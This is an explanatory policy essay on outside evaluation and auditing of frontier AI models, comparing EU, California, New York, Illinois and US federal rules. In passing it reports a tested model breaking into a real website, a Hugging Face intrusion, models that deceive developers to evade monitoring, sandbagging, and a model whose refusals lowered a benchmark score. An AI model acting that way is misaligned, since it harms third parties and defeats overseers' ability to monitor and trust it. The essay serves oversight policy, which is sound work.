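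Apollo's answer is to organise the work around specific safety claims that evaluators can try to verify or falsify. At OpenAI, for example, it will examine the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator could look for counterexamples in the logs, check which agents the logs leave out, and test whether the monitors would have caught an attempt. If the logs covered only 60% of agent activity, finding no attempts would be little evidence about the other 40%. This approach is much better than asking evaluators to look around generally, but somebody still has to choose the right claims. Evaluators also need time to look beyond those claims, because the biggest risk may be one that nobody thought to make a claim about.

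Critics also worry about capture, meaning that evaluators come to share the company's point of view. Embedding could make this worse, since people who share an office for a year tend to become friends, and some evaluators will want jobs at the company. METR already says that its need for good relationships with developers affected how it designed its four-company report and which redactions it resisted. GovAI suggests rotating staff, having non-embedded colleagues review the findings, and requiring a waiting period before evaluators can join the developer or a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

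A reply to the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that critics should point to bad decisions instead of personal connections. That is reasonable when outsiders can see the decisions. Heavily redacted reports often hide them, which makes rotation and waiting periods more important.

Security is a more practical concern for developers. Embedded evaluators may learn how a company trains its models, even from an overheard conversation. Remote testing has risks too, because a developer that gives outsiders deep access over the internet depends on their security as well as its own. On-site evaluators can use company devices in supervised rooms and take no files home. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can review sensitive material and report only the conclusion. This protects secrets but has the same drawback as a heavily redacted report.

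Outside testing can also cause harm directly. OpenAI says that one of its models, while being tested by Irregular, broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. The mistake was much like the one in Anthropic's tests with Irregular. Moving such tests into the developer's building would give one organisation control of the whole setup, but the Hugging Face incident began inside a developer's own systems.

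The last objection is cost, since companies have to vet evaluators, supervise them and answer their questions. For evaluators, the shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger problem than money. If five developers each hosted six evaluators for each of the three areas GovAI wants covered, that would take 90 people. Some would have to come from the teams that now test models before release.

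Apollo replies that one outside organisation can build expertise in detecting scheming and use it at several developers. Evaluators can also examine checkpoints while training continues, so their work does not have to delay a release. Incidents are also expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. A few evaluators would cost little by comparison if they prevented even one such incident, although nobody can yet estimate how often they would prevent one.

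### Which tests before release are still necessary?

Before release, a model's users are mostly employees whom the developer knows and can monitor, but afterwards they may include millions of strangers, some of whom want to commit crimes. Monitoring the agents a company runs internally reveals little about how much the model would help a novice work with a pathogen. Evaluators therefore still need to test the launch candidate for dangerous capabilities, and preferably a version without guardrails as well.

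Assessors also need to attack the public version's safeguards, since the internal version may not have the same filters and account controls. They need to test public agents for prompt injection and still need to briefly recheck the final checkpoint's behaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model is near a danger threshold or its developer is relying on a new kind of safeguard. The case for outside assessment is also strong for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

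Many of these tests need only API access, so outside evaluators can run them. Embedded evaluators can make the results more useful by checking whether the company releases the same checkpoint and safeguards that were tested, which outsiders currently have to take on trust.

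## What do laws and government agreements require?

Outside testing before release has mostly been voluntary. Some laws now cover it, but their requirements differ. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to test the model. A new Illinois law requires an outside audit of the company every year. California and New York only require developers to report how much they used outside evaluators. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

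As of December 2026, the EU and California rules are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois does not require audits until 2028.

| Regime | Who it covers | Must outsiders take part? | When | Rules on independence | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Yes, to test the model, with two exceptions | Before release, and again after some major changes | Evaluators need expertise, good security and a confidentiality agreement. Appendix 3.5 has no rule on fees or shares | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
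| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | No | Disclosure at each release | None | Safety framework, risk assessment summaries and the extent of outside involvement | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | No | Disclosure at each release | None | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
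| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Yes, to audit the company | Every year from 2028 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and fees cannot depend on the result | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | No, but the government asks to test hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The National Security Agency sets the threshold and applies it | The threshold is classified | None |

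### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

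The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a developer must test its model and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. The norm for most of these outside tests is 20 business days. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should also get enough computing power to rerun failed tests, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, "as appropriate", reasoning traces, activations and gradients. Few outside evaluators have had access this deep, though "as appropriate" leaves developers a lot of room to argue that a particular test didn't need it. Developers also may not store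 or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without their permission, which helps evaluators keep their tests secret.

A developer can skip outside evaluators in two cases, one of which is when it cannot find any who are qualified. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible because the field is so small, but a developer might also find nobody because it offers unattractive terms.

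The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
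- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored slightly lower than the July version on two difficult biology tests and 0.36 percentage points higher on hacking challenges. If the July version qualified as a reference model, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the August one needed no outside tests. But those benchmarks do not measure deception or sabotage. A developer that runs no new behaviour tests will not know of any new difference in behaviour, so the third condition is weakest when the developer has done little testing.

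Because of sampling error, equal scores on a short benchmark are also weak evidence of equal ability. The Code requires developers to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors, but does not specify how wide. A reference model released before the Code was published in July 2025 need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, but the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

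The Code has more requirements for updates than the American laws do. Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points, such as a certain amount of further training, which they choose and justify in advance. They must repeat the full assessment if their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if the way people use the model changes substantially. They must also review their safety framework at least every 12 months. An automated test is enough at a trigger point, so most updates would not involve outsiders.

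### California and New York

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law in full. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's approach to "using third parties" to assess these risks. When the company releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and report how far outside evaluators were involved.

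A company could therefore comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. But the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a published promise to use outside evaluators is binding until the company withdraws it. To withdraw it, the company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Under the law, developers also largely decide which updates require a new report. A company must publish one for a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

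New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025. She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system. The office can consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more detail about outside tests without passing another law.

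Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as one only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, might not qualify.

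### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It copies much of California's law and adds the first mandatory independent audit of AI developers in the United States. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay until 2028 gives companies time to build a compliance programme that also meets the other two states' requirements.

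The auditor must determine whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, disclosure and risk management. It must also explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and to any other material it reasonably needs. The company may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

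Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may not see all the evidence either.

The independence rules are stricter about money than the EU's Appendix 3.5. They prohibit shareholdings and result-based fees, and the audit report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit. This disclosure requirement probably covers pending job offers, which the AEF-1 checklist omits. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the researchers changed the system.

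### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside test under the EU Code could find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus. An Illinois audit would probably not find this, because the auditor does not have to test any model. The audit could find that the company released the model without a risk assessment it had promised, or that nobody had authority to stop the release. The auditor could also examine how the company manages risks from models it uses only internally, since the framework has to cover them.

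A company can pass the audit with an undemanding framework. Suppose its framework classifies a model as dangerous in biology only if the model scores at least 80% on one benchmark. A new model refuses many of the questions and scores 63%, and the company puts it on sale. An auditor who found that the company had run the test, applied the threshold and published an accurate summary could well conclude that the company had complied.

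That single score would not be enough for a developer to comply with any of the regimes. It would come closest to being enough as the test for biological risk under the three state laws, which set no minimum number of tests and no required level of elicitation. The developer would still have to publish a full framework covering subjects such as cybersecurity and internal use, and it could not make materially misleading statements about the risk. Concealing the refusals might count as such a statement.

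A benchmark score alone would not satisfy the EU Code. The Code requires developers to try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a relevant attacker would, reduce the chance of sandbagging, and test how well their safeguards work under attack. Even the exception for similarly safe models requires more than benchmark scores.

### The federal position in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), government agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability under the order. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The process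 does not ban models that reach the threshold or certify other models as safe.

If the 30 days in the longest federal window are calendar days, they include about 21 or 22 working days, which is about the EU's norm. However, the order covers only hacking, so it doesn't ensure that anyone tests for biological risks or deception.

OpenAI had already tried a staged release in June, before the framework was ready, when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline and that officials were discussing the next steps.

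The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it. CAISI, which had tested GPT-5.5 before release, does not make that decision. The Federation objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A company left off the list would find it hard to show that the decision was wrong.

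Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. The law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". In Illinois, the state agency can let companies follow federal law, regulation or guidance instead of the state's requirements, but only if the federal version includes substantially equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. Companies' voluntary promises would not qualify.

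The states still have considerable influence, because a developer is unlikely to keep a separate safety framework for each one. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

### Governments as evaluators

The government bodies with the technical skill to test frontier models often lack the legal power to demand access, and those with the power often lack the skill. UK AISI has built some of the best-known tests of frontier models, but it has no regulation to enforce and depends on developers for access. The European Commission can demand access, but in July 2025 the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* thought it had far too few staff to use this power well. In a statement published with the chapter, they called for the Commission to have 100 staff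 in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. They pointed to UK AISI as a model for recruitment because it pays well by government standards, hires fast and approaches candidates directly.

The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. A regulator with too few testers would then have to spread them over many models that are far from the frontier.

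The American states have mostly avoided this problem by not testing models themselves. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the state emergency management agency in Illinois, but the laws do not require either agency to rerun tests, such as those of a model's hacking ability. If a company and its critics disagree about what a result means, the state will need outside experts.

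### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

The strongest reason to require third-party assessment is that voluntary testing misses the companies least willing to be tested. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that several companies had published no safety framework and that many model cards left out safety evaluations. Requiring every developer to wait for outside tests also reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution, since a developer that alone waits four weeks gives its rivals a four-week lead.

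A legal duty to show a regulator that evaluators had adequate access would also give developers more reason to agree to evaluators' requests. At present, METR or SecureBio can ask for more time or a better checkpoint, but the developer can refuse.

The main practical objection is that there may not be enough qualified auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that Illinois has created no licence, registry or professional board for its auditors. They need "demonstrated competence", but nobody has to certify it. In California, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting only in 2030, so that an auditing industry could grow first, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require audits.

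If lawmakers wait to require audits, few firms will train auditors, because there will be no market for them. A fixed start date gives firms a reason to begin, and Illinois allowed about 18 months. That is probably enough time to train people to check records and interview staff, but it may not be enough to train many who can tell when a monitoring system is badly designed.

Cost matters most for the smaller companies. Suppose an audit takes six people at $500,000 each, or $3 million in total. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.015% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Either company would be fined at most $1 million the first time it skipped the audit, which is less than the audit would cost, although few large companies would want the publicity. The EU could fine the larger company up to about $600 million.

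Critics also worry that governments will set standards before anyone knows which tests work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. It treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

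The objection that the science is unsettled applies more to compulsory tests than to compulsory audits. A law that named a particular virology benchmark would soon be out of date, and developers would have a strong incentive to train for it. The EU Code avoids this by calling for "state-of-the-art" methods, which can change, but this leads to more arguments about what the phrase means. Audits depend less on settled science because they check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But an audit is only as useful as the promises it checks, so a state that starts with audits will eventually have to decide which promises are good enough.

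Some secrecy is also hard to avoid. A published threshold for hacking ability might help attackers choose a model, and a detailed account of how a model evades safeguards would help them more. This is a good reason to keep some tests classified, but not to let one agency both write the standard and judge the results without outside review. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities. This would take extra time and staff, and the public would still not see the results, but people outside the NSA could point out its mistakes.
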